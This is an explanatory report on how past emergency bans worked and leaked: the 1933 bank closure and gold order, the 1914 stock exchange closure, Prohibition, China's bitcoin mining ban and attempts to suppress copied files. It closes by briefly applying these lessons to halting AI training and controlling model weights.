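The closure stopped banks, but $7.25 billion in notes and coin was already outside them. People could still spend that cash, but they were reluctant to. Jabaily reports that 28 people in a Bronx traffic court served a day in jail rather than pay fines of $2 to $5. Boston's pushcart peddlers refused customers who offered large notes, because they would have had to give change.

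Others managed without cash. Shops extended more credit for household goods, railways promised not to strand travellers, and a Baptist church in El Paso accepted IOUs. A toothpaste maker offered three tubes with three months to pay. Some towns and businesses issued scrip, local IOUs that people used like money. The Treasury printed $10 million of its own scrip, but Secretary William Woodin decided not to issue it, mainly because he feared people would not accept it at face value.

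These substitutes were clumsy. Scrip is useful only among people who trust its issuer, and a shopkeeper can sell on credit only until his own suppliers want to be paid. The substitutes also didn't undermine the closure, which was meant to stop withdrawals, because a customer who bought groceries on credit took nothing out of a bank.

### The order to hand in gold

Jaremski and colleagues report that the public also returned gold, depositing $370 million in gold coin and gold certificates (notes exchangeable for gold) between 4 and 15 March and another $260 million in the rest of the month. On 5 April Roosevelt issued Executive Order 6102, which banned people from hoarding gold. Owners had until 1 May to hand in their gold or face up to ten years in prison, a $10,000 fine, or both, according to FEE, a free-market group that condemns the order. Each person could keep up to $100 in gold coin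 and certificates, and collectors could keep rare coins, according to CoinWeek's *The 1933 Double Eagle*.

Banks obeyed the March proclamation because they couldn't operate secretly. A household could keep coins in a drawer without anyone's cooperation, and officials had no list of who owned coins.

Many households apparently kept their gold illegally. Henderson (2010) quotes a footnote from Milton Friedman and Anna Schwartz's history of American money. The Federal Reserve had removed $287 million of gold coin from its past statistics on money in circulation. Friedman and Schwartz added up the coin that people had lost, exported without a record or returned after 1934, and could explain less than half of that sum. They concluded that people were illegally holding most of the $287 million in January 1934. At the old official price of $20.67 an ounce, the full sum is about 430 tonnes of gold.

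This is an estimate by elimination, so any error in the figures for lost or exported coin would change it. The amount is still large next to the $630 million that came back in March, part of which was paper certificates. People who kept their coins also gained, at least on paper, because the government raised the official price of gold to $35 an ounce in early 1934. A kept coin was then worth 69% more than the Treasury would have paid for it in 1933.

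### The exchange that closed for four months

A much narrower halt in 1914 lasted much longer than the 1933 bank closure. The New York Stock Exchange closed on 31 July, as the First World War was starting. Europeans owned many American shares, and Treasury Secretary William McAdoo wanted to stop them from selling and taking the proceeds home in gold, according to The Saturday Evening Post's *Why Wall Street Closed Its Doors for Four Months* (2023).

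The halt was easy to order. Less than 15 minutes before the 10 a.m. opening, the New York Stock Exchange's governing board voted to close, after the banker J. P. Morgan Jr. relayed a suggestion from McAdoo (Silber 2003, *What Happened to Liquidity When World War I Shut the NYSE?*). Nearly all the regional exchanges closed as well. On 3 August an advertisement offered an emergency market run by the Curb, a group of brokers who normally traded smaller companies' shares outdoors. The Curb's chairman repudiated the advertisement the next day.

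But people still owned their shares, and some needed to sell. Unofficial trading began within about eight days on New Street, behind the exchange. By 11 August the exchange's president, Henry Noble, was worried about it. The exchange forbade its members to trade there or to settle trades for those who did, but it had no power over outsiders. Silber thinks most of the brokers came from the Curb and a smaller rival exchange.

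Noble also persuaded the leading newspapers not to print New Street prices. The *Morning Telegraph*, a theatre and horse-racing paper that didn't depend on Wall Street for news, printed them anyway. Noble's committee cut out the tables and pasted them into its records, where Silber found them.

At its height the market had about 35 brokers, who dealt only in cash. The *New York Times* later estimated average volume from September to November at 8,000 to 12,000 shares a day, with 40,000 on the busiest days in October. The same stocks had averaged about 250,000 a day before the closure, so New Street handled roughly 3% to 5% of normal volume, and 16% on its busiest days. These are one newspaper's estimates, and they leave out the trades the exchange itself was arranging.

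The Wall Street Journal claimed that New Street's prices were no more legitimate than those of refugees selling shares at discounts of 30% to 40%. Silber tested this with quotations for 71 stocks on 28 days between 25 August and 26 October. In September, prices averaged about 2.5% below the last official close. In late October, when the war news worsened, they averaged a little under 9% below it. Trading cost more than on the exchange, because the average gap between brokers' buying and selling prices was 2.47% instead of 1.34%. Someone who bought $1,000 of shares and sold them immediately would have lost about $25 instead of $13.

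The exchange had tried to compete through its clearing house, which from 12 August matched buyers and sellers, but only at or above the closing prices of 30 July. This minimum was meant to support the official market, but when the market price fell below it, sellers there couldn't find buyers, and customers went to the unofficial market on New Street. New Street offered better terms to both sides about 63% of the time. Its spreads narrowed as its prices fell further below the official minimum, which Silber takes as a sign that trade was moving there.

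Silber's quotations end in October, but Bender and Schneider later gathered data for the full nineteen weeks in *More News from New Street*. By Silber's account, the exchange reopened for bonds on 28 November and for stocks on 12 December, although The Saturday Evening Post gives 15 December for stocks. The New Street market then disappeared.

Trading on New Street may have prolonged the halt it evaded. McAdoo wanted the new Federal Reserve Banks running before the exchange reopened, and they did not open until 16 November. Silber argues that McAdoo could wait partly because people who badly needed to sell could do so on New Street. Noble called this trading a "safety valve", so long as it stayed small and out of the newspapers.

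### The five questions and the effect of time

| Question | Bank closure, 1933 | Gold order, 1933 | Exchange closure, 1914 |
|---|---|---|---|
| How many parties must act? | Twelve Reserve Banks, then 16,790 banks | Everyone with more than $100 in gold | One exchange, then the regional ones |
| Can they see the activity and stop it? | Yes | Only their own gold | Only among their members |
| Will they obey? | Yes, most were already closed or restricted | Many did not | Members mostly did, outsiders did not |
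| Can people do it another way? | Credit, IOUs and scrip, all clumsy | Not needed, since they could hide the gold | New Street |
| Does what is in circulation keep working? | Cash did | Gold did | Share certificates did |

The first banks reopened seven days after the national bank holiday began. The New Street market took about eight days to appear after the New York Stock Exchange closed in 1914. Had the exchange also reopened after a week, there might have been no rival market for Silber to study, and leakage, the share of trading that moved elsewhere, would have stayed near zero.

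Besides having more time, the Curb's brokers already knew how to trade shares on a pavement, so they could start almost at once. Nobody could improvise a national system for clearing cheques in a week, and probably not in nineteen either. A longer bank closure would more likely have led to thousands of local arrangements, with each town's scrip losing value outside it. Woodin feared this when he asked where the country would be with IOUs, scrip and certificates "floating all around".

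Each day of the closure also did more harm to people who had done nothing wrong, which put pressure on the government to end it. Licensing relieved that pressure by letting about 10,000 banks reopen in the first week while the doubtful ones stayed shut. The gold order created no similar pressure, because hoarding gold cost a household almost nothing from month to month.

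## What happened when a ban fell on many small operators?

Households that defied the gold order only had to keep their coins at home. Running a banned trade takes more work, because someone has to buy materials, run equipment and find customers, and the police may notice any of those steps. The United States banned the liquor trade in 1920, and China banned bitcoin mining, which is done by running computers, in 2021. Both bans cut the activity sharply at first, but a large part of it continued in secret.

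### A trade with licences and records

Before Prohibition, liquor looked like an easy industry to close. The federal Wickersham Commission's *Report on the Enforcement of the Prohibition Laws of the United States* (1931) notes that from 1862 until the First World War every brewery and distillery held a federal licence and had to file elaborate records. Liquor supplied more than a quarter of national revenue for many of those years. Large corporations had also taken over from local brewers and distillers. The government therefore knew who the producers were and could reach much of the industry through a limited number of firms.

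Some states had already banned liquor, but it came in from neighbouring states. The Supreme Court held that a dry state could not stop shipments from a wet one, and Congress did not close that gap until 1913. By 1917, 26 states had prohibition laws.

The first national restrictions were emergency measures. After the United States entered the war in 1917, Congress banned the making and import of spirits for drinking and let the president limit beer and wine. A second law, passed on 21 November 1918, ten days after the fighting stopped, ended the making of beer and wine after 1 May 1919 and the sale of all liquor after 30 June. The Eighteenth Amendment to the Constitution made the ban permanent in January 1920, and the Volstead Act set out how to enforce it.

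### What the law left open

The amendment banned making, transporting and selling liquor but not drinking it, according to the National Law Enforcement Officers Memorial Fund's *The Wickersham Commission and its effect on Prohibition*. People could keep at home whatever they had bought before the ban. Doctors could prescribe whiskey, clergy could obtain wine for services, and factories could buy industrial alcohol. Households could make cider and fruit juice as long as it was not intoxicating, a provision the Wickersham Commission called an "invitation to hypocrisy and evasion". Inspectors could hardly check whether these drinks were intoxicating without entering people's homes.

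Drinkers soon drew on all of these. The commission's list of illicit sources includes diverted medicinal, sacramental, scientific and industrial alcohol, smuggling, illegal stills, illegal breweries and home production. Closing the licensed firms did nothing to stop the last four, because the people involved had never needed a licence or did not intend to get one.

The federal government began with about 1,500 prohibition agents for a country of 106 million people and still had fewer than 3,000 a decade later. Bourbon Veach (2025), a blog on whiskey history, gives the commission's figures for 1929, when officers seized 15,370 distilleries and 1,140,063 gallons of spirits. That is 42 distilleries a day, or more than five a year for every agent, yet the trade survived. The commission concluded that the government could not enforce the law without spending far more.

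More agents might not have been enough, because some enforcers were helping to break the law. The Wickersham Commission pointed to a decade of prosecutions for conspiracy, some involving the police and prosecutors of whole communities. In the leakage formula, c had fallen among officials as well as drinkers.

The ban also changed what people drank. The Cato Institute, which opposes prohibition, argues that the main cost of selling an illegal product is avoiding detection, which favours strong, compact drinks over weak, bulky ones. It takes roughly ten lorries of beer to carry the alcohol in one lorry of whiskey. Prices collected by the economist Irving Fisher fit this argument, with beer rising by more than 700% and spirits by 270%. The Cato Institute says that Americans ended up drinking more spirits than before the ban. Large breweries were hard to hide, and when they closed, some of their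 customers switched to spirits, which one person could make in a shed.

### How much people went on drinking

Nobody recorded sales of illegal liquor, so economists have had to infer consumption from its effects. Miron and Zwiebel did this in *Alcohol Consumption During Prohibition* (1991), using statistics on deaths, mental illness and crime linked to alcohol. They assumed that a given rate of liver disease or drunkenness reflected about the same amount of drinking during Prohibition as it had when liquor was legal.

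By one estimate, alcohol consumption fell at the start of Prohibition to about 30% of its earlier level, then climbed back to about 60–70% over the next several years. Consumption was virtually the same just after repeal in 1933 as in the last years of the ban, which suggests that by then the law was doing little to reduce drinking. The Depression complicates that reading, since many people who could now drink legally had less money to spend on alcohol.

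By this estimate, the spirits seized in 1929 were a small share of what people drank. Boston University's *The 100th Anniversary of Prohibition Reminds Us That Bans Rarely Work* puts drinking before the ban at roughly 2.3 gallons of pure alcohol per person a year. If 80 million people drank at 60% of that rate, they drank about 110 million gallons a year. The seized spirits would have been about 1% of this even if they had been pure alcohol.

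Each measure behind the estimate has its own bias. Deaths from cirrhosis, a liver disease, fall soon after people drink less, because the liver partly recovers. But heavier drinking takes years or decades to kill, so cirrhosis figures probably understate the rebound in drinking. Arrests for drunkenness depend on how keen the police are to make them. Bad liquor can poison people, so deaths from alcohol may rise even if people drink less.

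Part of the decline in cirrhosis also came before national Prohibition began in 1920. In *Alcohol Prohibition and Cirrhosis*, Dills and Miron (2003) suggest that wartime federal restrictions may have contributed to this early decline, and they found that state bans had a minimal effect. Boston University's article instead attributes the dip and the rebound to a severe recession in 1920 and 1921, which left people unable to afford illegal liquor until the economy recovered.

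Miron (1999), in *The Effect of Alcohol Prohibition on Alcohol Consumption*, moved further from the 1991 result, concluding that the ban had only a modest effect on drinking and may even have increased it. He suggested that drinkers may not have cared much about price, that the ban may have made alcohol more attractive, or that prices may not have risen much because illegal sellers paid no taxes and ignored regulations. He thought the data gave some support to the last explanation, which is hard to reconcile with Fisher's prices. Fisher was a prominent supporter of Prohibition and used high prices as evidence that it was working, so he may have exaggerated them. But he reported an eightfold rise in the price of beer, and even a heavily exaggerated figure of that size would be consistent with a large increase.

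Historians of public health have challenged the conventional view that Prohibition failed. *Did Prohibition Really Work?* (Blocker, 2006) argues that this view rests on weak historical evidence. The dispute is mostly about how much of the fall in drinking the law caused. Even at its lowest, drinking was probably still about 30% of its pre-Prohibition level, and it later rose to 60–70%, though these estimates have wide margins of error.

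### China bans bitcoin mining

Bitcoin miners run specialised machines that make enormous numbers of guesses at a numerical puzzle. The first miner to find an answer adds the next batch of payments to Bitcoin's shared ledger and earns new coins. A miner's chance of winning depends on its share of all the guesses made worldwide.

Analysts measure mining capacity in exahashes per second (EH/s), where one exahash is 10¹⁸ guesses. Like AI data centres, mining machines need specialised chips, cooling and a lot of electricity, so China's ban is the closest precedent for a government halting computation.

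China had 75.53% of the world's Bitcoin mining capacity in September 2019, according to Rauchs (2021) in *Geographic shift*, an article from the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance. Its share had fallen to about half before the government acted in 2021, according to The Block's *New data confirm that many Bitcoin miners kept operating in China*.

The ban took hold quickly. The world's Bitcoin mining capacity fell 38% in June 2021, and the Cambridge data showed no mining in mainland China in July and August. When Cambridge published those figures in October, *U.S. leapfrogs China to become the world's #1 Bitcoin miner* (Mathis, 2021) reported that the crackdown had effectively eliminated mining there. But the next set of data put China at 22.29% of world capacity in September, making it the second-largest mining country again.

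### Why the reading of zero was probably wrong

The Cambridge figures are based on miners' IP addresses, the numbers that identify a connection to the internet. Most miners join a pool, a group that combines its members' guesses and shares the winnings. According to the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *Methodology*, a few pools sort their members' IP addresses by country and send Cambridge the totals. These pools cover only 32–38% of world mining capacity, and most of them used to have their headquarters in China. Cambridge assumes that the rest of the world's miners are spread across countries in the same proportions.

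A miner can appear to be in another country by connecting through a server there. Cambridge's figures for August 2021 put Germany at 4.48% of world mining and Ireland at 4.68%, although Cambridge knew of no meaningful mining in either. This normally costs the miner money, because a distant connection delays messages and a late answer may earn nothing. After a ban, miners have reason to accept that loss to avoid the police.

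In *Bitcoin mining* (2022), the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance doubts that China's share of the world's Bitcoin mining capacity rose from nothing to more than a fifth in a month, because miners could not have found or built hidden sites that fast. It thinks a significant share of them kept mining throughout, at first making themselves appear to be abroad and later, as they grew more confident, connecting through servers inside China.

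World capacity gives a rough check, because analysts infer it from how quickly the network solves its puzzles, without using miners' addresses. Suppose China had 50% of the world's capacity and miners elsewhere changed nothing. A 38-point drop would leave China with 12 of the remaining 62 points, or about 19%, which is close to the 22% that Cambridge reported for September. That would mean about a quarter of Chinese mining never stopped. But the result depends heavily on the starting share. At 45%, China would be left with about 11% of the reduced total, and Rauchs, who took China's earlier share to be roughly equal to the 38% drop, concluded that its miners had all stopped together. If capacity elsewhere grew during June, more Chinese machines would have shut down than this calculation implies.

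So the ban did switch off most of the machines, at least for a while. The error was to assume that miners who had disappeared from the map had stopped mining. Any government that judges a halt by operators' own reports could make the same mistake.

### Where the machines went

World capacity fell to a low of 57.47 EH/s on 27 June 2021. Less than six months later, on 21 December, it was 193.64 EH/s, almost back to its level before the ban. Single-day figures are noisy, so the low exaggerates the depth of the fall. In February 2022 capacity set a new record of 248.11 EH/s.

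Mining machines are about the size of a shoebox, and each can work anywhere with power and an internet connection. Between the end of April and the end of August, according to Rauchs, Kazakhstan's share of world capacity rose from 8.2% to 18.1% and the United States' from 16.8% to 35.4%. Some of that rise occurred because every other country's share goes up when China's disappears, but capacity in the United States also rose in absolute terms, from 26.18 EH/s in June to 70.97 EH/s the following January.

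Relocated Chinese machines don't explain all of this growth. American capacity had already risen by two-thirds between January and June 2021, and at that pace it would have reached about 53 EH/s by January 2022 anyway. The Cambridge data track connections, not individual machines, so they don't show how many of the new American machines came from China.

Bitcoin's design also rewarded anyone who kept mining. Its software adjusts the difficulty of the puzzle about every two weeks so the network finds answers at a steady rate however many machines are guessing. After the network lost 38% of its capacity and the puzzle became easier, each remaining machine earned about 61% more coins (1 ÷ 0.62 ≈ 1.61). Higher prices gave illegal brewers a similar incentive.

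Mining capacity in Kazakhstan, where some of the miners had moved, peaked at 27.31 EH/s in October 2021. Power cuts and a week-long internet shutdown then forced miners there to suspend work, and the government raised taxes on mining and began to pursue unregistered operators. Relocation may also have made mining dirtier, since the Cambridge centre cites research suggesting that the ban worsened Bitcoin's environmental footprint. Drinkers had likewise moved to stronger liquor under Prohibition, and in both cases the substitute was probably worse than the original.

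### Five years of underground mining

People in China have kept mining despite the ban, which is still in place. The most recent estimates come from Hashrate Index, which belongs to Luxor, a company that sells hardware and services to miners. According to its *Top 10 Bitcoin Mining Countries of 2026* (2026), Hashrate Index combines data from pools with machine sales and the use of particular control software, so its figures are not strictly comparable with Cambridge's. The late 2025 figure comes from Hashrate Index's *Global Hashrate Heatmap Update* (2025), and the 2026 figures come from Philpot's *Global Hashrate Heatmap Update* (2026).

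| Date | China's share of world mining | Capacity in China | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2019 | 75.5% | n/a | Rauchs |
| Before the 2021 ban | About half | n/a | The Block |
| July–August 2021 | 0% reported | 0 reported | Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance |
| September 2021 | 22.3% | 30 EH/s | Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance |
| January 2022 | 21.1% | About 40 EH/s | Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance |
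| Late 2025 | 14.1% | 145 EH/s | Hashrate Index |
| Early 2026 | 11.7% | 125 EH/s | Philpot |
| Mid-2026 | 12.2% | 115 EH/s | Philpot |

China's share of Bitcoin mining has nearly halved since January 2022, but its mining capacity has almost tripled because the world total has grown about fivefold. Newer machines make more guesses with the same electricity, so power use has probably grown much less than capacity.

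The fall between late 2025 and early 2026 followed a crackdown in the western region of Xinjiang, where about 400,000 machines went offline in December 2025. If those machines account for the whole loss of 20 EH/s, each made about 50 trillion guesses a second. At that speed, the 115 EH/s still running in China would require more than two million machines, or fewer if some are faster. The authorities had removed about 14% of the country's capacity, but the remaining capacity was still higher than a year before the crackdown.

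Falling prices cut mining capacity by about as much elsewhere, without any order to shut down. Bitcoin lost half its value between October 2025 and mid-2026, and world mining capacity fell by about 12% from its peak as owners switched off older machines. China's capacity fell by only 8% in the first half of 2026, when miners there faced both falling prices and police enforcement.

Electricity is the nearest thing mining has to a control point. A big site draws enough power for a grid company to notice, so underground miners in China turned to small, scattered sites and off-grid power. Iran had about 9 EH/s of capacity until American and Israeli strikes damaged its energy infrastructure in February 2026. When the grid came under emergency management, capacity fell to about 2 EH/s and stayed there. But in Venezuela, estimated capacity rose from 5 to 6 EH/s in the months around a renewed national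 ban in May 2026. According to Philpot, this is because the state does most of the mining there, on power the grid can't use, and the ban is aimed at private miners.

### Would a short halt have done better?

Prohibition lasted almost 14 years, and China's mining ban has no end date. In one respect, they understate how well a halt of days or weeks could work, because both had their largest effect in the first months, before people had adjusted. China's ban switched off more than a third of the world's mining within a month, and if it had ended then, hardly any machines would have had time to reach Kazakhstan.

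Surprise would also help an emergency order, because it would leave people no time to stock up. Americans had a year between the ratification of the Eighteenth Amendment and the start of the permanent ban, and they could legally drink what they had stored.

Acting quickly does less to prevent concealment. A miner can connect through a foreign server in minutes, and many appear to have done so as soon as China acted. The early success also came mainly from large, visible sites, so a government trying to stop the last quarter of an activity would have made little progress in the first week. That may not matter if the aim is to save electricity, but a halt on AI that left a quarter of the relevant computers running would do little to prevent a harm that a single holdout can cause.

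A halt by one country is also weaker when the equipment can be moved. Within six months, China's order had led operators to move equipment abroad. A halt on AI chips could have the same result, depending on where the chips are and how many must work together. The only clear protection is for the likely destinations to join the halt, as Canada did when it closed its airspace in 2001.

No one can be sure at the start that an emergency measure will be short. The wartime ban on selling liquor began more than seven months after the fighting ended and continued until permanent Prohibition replaced it. Brewers who had stopped for the war could not legally sell ordinary beer again before the permanent ban arrived. An operator who expects a halt to be extended like this has good reason to start looking for a way around it on the first day.

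## Can information be recalled once it has been copied?

People who share information still have it, unlike the Chinese miners who shipped their machines to Kazakhstan or the households that handed in their gold coins. Someone who sends a song to a friend keeps the song, and both of them can now send it to other people. A digital copy costs almost nothing to make and works as well as the file it came from.

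Copying lets an activity recover from enforcement that would cripple a trade in physical goods. Suppose 1,000 people hold a file, the number of copies doubles every week, and a government persuades 99% of the holders to delete theirs. At the same rate, the remaining ten copies would become 1,280 in seven weeks. Bootleggers, by contrast, had to build or buy a replacement for every still they lost.

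No outsider can verify that a holder has deleted every copy of a file. Electricity use can reveal a large bitcoin mine, but a file on an unplugged drive uses none. A recall would depend on every holder's word, and it would fail if one of them lied and started sharing the file again.

Courts have therefore mostly gone after the services that help people find and fetch copies.

### Napster's index

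Napster, launched in 1999, let people copy music from one another's computers. *A&M Records, Inc. v. Napster, Inc.* (2001), Judge Robert Beezer's federal appeals court opinion in the record companies' case against Napster, describes how it worked. When a user connected, Napster's software sent the names of the music files on that user's computer to Napster's servers, which kept a list of the files currently available. Another user typed in a song or artist, and the server returned the matching names. It then passed on the internet address of the computer holding the chosen file, and the music went directly from that computer to the user's without passing through Napster's servers.

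Napster's index was a control point even though the copying was spread across many users. In July 2000 a district court ordered Napster to stop helping people copy the record companies' music, which may have made up more than 70% of the files on offer. The appeals court suspended that order, then largely upheld it in February 2001 but told the lower court to modify it. The modified order required Napster to keep the companies' songs out of its index. This was difficult because the index held only file names, which users had chosen and sometimes misspelled.

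According to *A&M Records v. Napster* (2002), the district court monitored Napster for three months, found its compliance unsatisfactory, and ordered it to disable file transfers until its compliance improved. The appeals court upheld that order too. The service had been offline since July 2001 and never came back in its old form.

Napster shut down a year after the first court order, and legal argument took up almost all of that time. Its engineers could have switched off the servers in minutes. But the shutdown removed only the list of songs. The songs themselves were still on users' hard drives, and other programs could already search for them.

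### Networks without a centre

Gnutella, one of those programs, appeared in 2000 and had no central index. Each computer passed a search to several others, which passed it on again, until it reached a computer that had the file. This was wasteful at first. *Mapping the Gnutella Network*, a measurement study, found that in November 2000 only 36% of the traffic on one sampled connection consisted of searches, and the rest was overhead. In December 2000, the network's messages made up about 1.7% of traffic on US internet backbones, the main long-distance links. After June 2001, newer versions of the software had raised the share of searches to 92%, so Gnutella became a more efficient replacement for Napster around the time Napster went offline.

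The record industry then began suing individual users, and in early 2004 the press reported that the number of file sharers had halved. Karagiannis, Broido and colleagues, in *Is P2P dying or just hiding?*, checked this against recordings of traffic on a backbone link between San Jose and Seattle. (P2P, or peer-to-peer, means that users' computers exchange files directly.)

Earlier counts had relied on port numbers, which identify the program a packet of data is meant for. The first file-sharing programs used fixed ports and were easy to recognise, but newer ones picked a port at random. Karagiannis and colleagues instead looked for the distinctive characters at the start of these programs' messages. Privacy rules limited them to the first 44 bytes of each packet, and addressing information usually took up 40 of those. To catch file sharing that the remaining four bytes did not reveal, they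 also counted most other traffic to and from any computer they had identified as sharing files, but not ordinary web browsing or email.

| Direction of traffic | File sharing, May 2003 | File sharing, January 2004 |
|---|---|---|
| Southbound | 26.0 million bits a second | 33.4 million bits a second |
| Northbound | 70.3 million bits a second | 63.2 million bits a second |
| Total | 96.3 million bits a second | 96.6 million bits a second |

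The total had barely moved, and its share of all traffic on the link rose from about 9% to 11%. Karagiannis and colleagues claim in their abstract that they never saw the share fall in their data, but it fell slightly in the northbound direction, from 10.7% to 9.9%.

The measurement compares only two single hours on one link, and the 2004 hour was later in the day, when more home users would have been online. Steady traffic also does not rule out a fall in the number of users, since a few people exchanging films can generate as much traffic as many exchanging songs. The team counted more internet addresses taking part in 2004, but cautioned that automated scanning can inflate such counts. On the other hand, its methods would have missed encrypted transfers, and people afraid of a lawsuit have a reason to tell a pollster that they have stopped. In a longer report, *File-sharing in the Internet*,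 the same researchers called estimates of this traffic unreliable in general.

The lawsuits did change which programs people used. Most of the suits were against users of FastTrack, the network behind the program Kazaa. FastTrack's share of file-sharing traffic fell, while traffic on the newer BitTorrent system more than doubled. FastTrack's remaining traffic was also moving to random ports, so some of the activity missing from the usual statistics was still going on, as with China's bitcoin miners.

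### Closing the site that holds the links

Many people preferred streaming websites to decentralised networks. Like Napster, the German site Kino.to was an index. It linked to films and television episodes that were almost all stored on other companies' servers. The police closed it without warning on 8 June 2011, and courts later sentenced six of its managers to up to four and a half years in prison. The site had offered about ten links for each film, and most of the copies behind them stayed online after the closure.

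*Catch Me if You Can* (Aguiar, Claussen and Peukert, 2018) uses the complete web-browsing records for that year of 5,000 people each in Germany, France, Italy and the United Kingdom. Almost nobody outside Germany used kino.to, so the other three countries showed what would probably have happened without the raid. Kino.to had received 79% of German visits to unlicensed streaming sites. If its users had given up those visits, total visits would have fallen by roughly that much. They fell by 27%, which suggests that about two-thirds of the lost visits went to other sites.

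The drop was deepest in the first five weeks. Four weeks after the raid a new site, kinoX.to, opened and immediately took 20% of the market. By the eighth week kinoX.to, a group of 17 smaller sites and an older rival had about a third each. The police had reached 79% of the market with one raid, but would now have needed two raids to reach two-thirds of it.

About 57% of kino.to's users had visited no other unlicensed site, and after the closure they increased their use of alternatives less than the users who had. They also made 2.6% more visits to cinema websites, the only sign that some of them turned to paid films. Publicity also worked against the police. Germans who had never used kino.to but read news about its closure increased their visits to unlicensed sites by about 35%, and almost half of the articles people read mentioned alternatives. This group had only 100 people in the sample,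 so the size of the effect is uncertain.

Among all Germans in the sample, visits to unlicensed sites fell by 4.5%, and Aguiar and colleagues found no overall increase in lawful viewing. The 4.5% is an average across individuals, 83% of whom had never used kino.to, so it probably understates the fall in total visits. But by the end of the year, visits had almost returned to their earlier level.

Repeated closures may have less effect each time. *Assessing the Aftermath* (2025) examined police seizures of websites that sell attacks that flood other sites with traffic. Daily visits to the seized sites fell from more than 20,000 to about 2,500 within two weeks. Some sites reopened under new addresses, and a second wave of seizures cut their traffic by 70%, but it recovered after two weeks.

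Lawful alternatives may have reduced piracy more than raids did. Aguiar and colleagues cite Dutch surveys in which the share of people pirating music fell from 35% to 23% between 2008 and 2012, while the share pirating video rose from 11% to 18%. The surveyors attributed the difference to how people rated the price and availability of licensed music and video. Quintais and Poort (2019), in *The Decline of Online Piracy*, likewise credit markets rather than enforcement with reducing infringement.

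### Closing the site that holds the files

Megaupload was a bigger target than kino.to because it stored the files itself. Users uploaded a file and shared the link. The site held 25 million gigabytes and reportedly accounted for 4% of the world's internet traffic. American authorities seized its servers on 19 January 2012, and within three days nobody could download anything from it.

Danaher and Smith (2014) estimated the raid's effect on film sales in *Gone in 60 Seconds*, using three major studios' weekly figures for digital sales and rentals in 12 countries. They could not observe what sales would have been without the raid, so they compared countries where Megaupload had been popular with countries where it had not. In December 2011, nearly 17% of internet users in Spain visited Megaupload or its streaming site, compared with under 2% in the United States.

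Sales rose more in countries where a larger share of internet users had visited Megaupload. For each extra percentage point, weekly sales after the shutdown were roughly 2.5% to 3.3% higher than they would otherwise have been. On the lower estimate, that means a rise of about 5% in the United States and 52% in Spain, though Spaniards had been buying only about 2,400 films a week from these studios, compared with about 166,000 for Americans. Over 18 weeks, the studios' digital revenue was 6.5–8.5% higher across the 12 countries.

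Danaher and Smith ran the same test on the following winter, when no such site closed, and found no similar pattern. But their sales result depends mostly on France, Spain, Belgium and Mexico, where the site was most popular. At their assumed prices of $15 per purchase and $4.50 per rental, the gain is $400,000 to $500,000 a week. They acknowledge that this is tiny for a site with 66.6 million registered users, the number listed in the indictment, although their data covered only digital sales from three studios.

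The raid also frightened other hosts. Aguiar and colleagues report that within days two competitors, Filesonic and Fileserve, let people download only files they had uploaded themselves. They also cite research showing that new storage sites then opened at a faster rate than before. Megaupload's founder, Kim Dotcom, launched a new one exactly a year after the raid. Danaher and Smith had no data beyond 18 weeks, so they could not tell whether the new buyers went back to piracy.

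A study of 1,344 films in 49 countries, described in Tom's Hardware's *Research*, found that box-office revenue fell slightly after the closure, though the fall was not always statistically significant. Revenue rose for blockbusters showing on more than 500 screens. Aguiar and colleagues suggest that smaller films had benefited when people who saw pirated copies recommended them to others.

### A program on a T-shirt

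The film studios had earlier tried to suppress DeCSS, a program that unscrambled DVDs. They had scrambled the discs so that only licensed players could show them. In 1999 a Norwegian teenager, Jon Johansen, and two others published the program. The studios could not easily change the scrambling method, because millions of players already in people's homes depended on it.

In Universal City Studios v. Reimerdes, eight studios sued several people who had put the program online. In January 2000 Judge Lewis Kaplan ordered the defendants to take it down. The remaining defendant, Eric Corley, who published a hackers' magazine, took it down but kept a list of links to other sites that had it. By July the list had grown to nearly 500. In August Kaplan permanently barred him from posting the program or knowingly linking to it, and an appeals court upheld the order in 2001.

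Kaplan explained the difficulty by comparing two kinds of epidemic. Closing a poisoned well ends the outbreak it caused, but finding the first patient does little to stop a disease that people pass to one another. He thought DeCSS was spreading in the second way, but he issued the injunction anyway, partly to warn others that courts would act.

Corley obeyed, but the program remained easy to find. Opponents of the ruling printed the code on T-shirts, turned it into a poem and encoded it in a prime number. In 2004 a California appeals court struck down an injunction in a separate trade-secret case because the program had spread so widely that the method was probably no longer secret.

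### Files for printed guns

In May 2013, Defense Distributed, a Texas company, published files for a mostly plastic pistol that people could make with a 3D printer. Within days the State Department told the company to remove them, because posting them online might count as exporting arms data without a licence. The company complied, but Forbes reported that people had already downloaded the files more than 100,000 times in two days.

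The company sued in 2015 and lost its first attempt to get the restriction lifted while the case continued. In 2018 the Trump administration settled and agreed to let it publish. The company put files online on 27 July, and four days later Robert Lasnik, a federal judge in Seattle, blocked the settlement at the request of several states. Defense Distributed took the files down again.

The company argued that the files were already available elsewhere. Lasnik answered that publishing them openly could still do harm, even if a skilled searcher might find them somewhere obscure on the internet. He may well have been right about casual users, but neither he nor Kaplan had data like the German browsing records to show how many people their orders deterred.

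Lasnik struck down the settlement's terms in 2019. The government then moved most such files to the Commerce Department's export rules, and in 2021 another appeals court lifted his order blocking the transfer, holding that Congress had barred courts from reviewing the decision. The Commerce rules require a licence to post printer-ready files. None of these orders removed the copies that had been on foreign websites since 2013.

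### Why the first release matters most

While one party holds the only copy of a file, a court needs to order just that party not to share it. After publication, anyone with a copy can share it. A court that delays publication can still allow it a year later, but it cannot undo a publication.

The appeals court that ruled against Defense Distributed in 2016 relied on this asymmetry. If it wrongly kept the files offline, the company could still publish them after winning its case, but if it wrongly allowed them, they would stay on foreign websites more or less for ever, whoever won. Judge Edith Jones dissented, objecting that the majority had let the government restrain speech without deciding whether the restriction was likely to be lawful. Her objection is a strong one, because every publication is irreversible and the majority's reasoning would favour censorship in almost any case where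 the government claimed a serious danger.

Once copies of a file have spread, closing the most convenient source mainly affects people who won't look for another. After kino.to closed, Germans who had used only that site moved to other sites less than those who already knew some, and after Megaupload closed, a few of its users began paying for films. Such closures can be worthwhile for a film studio, whose losses grow with the number of people pirating its films, but they do little against a danger that one person with a copy can create.

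Control before release lasts only until the first leak. The film companies had to give the unscrambling method to every manufacturer of DVD players, and Johansen's group worked it out from a single licensed player. A company that keeps a file on its own servers, as developers of closed AI models do with their weights, has far fewer places to guard.

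## Could a halt stop the training of new AI models?

Training a large AI model takes thousands of chips that only a few companies make, so a government could count the chips and close the data centers that use them. A trained model's weights are harder to control because, unlike chips, they can be copied in minutes by anyone who has them.

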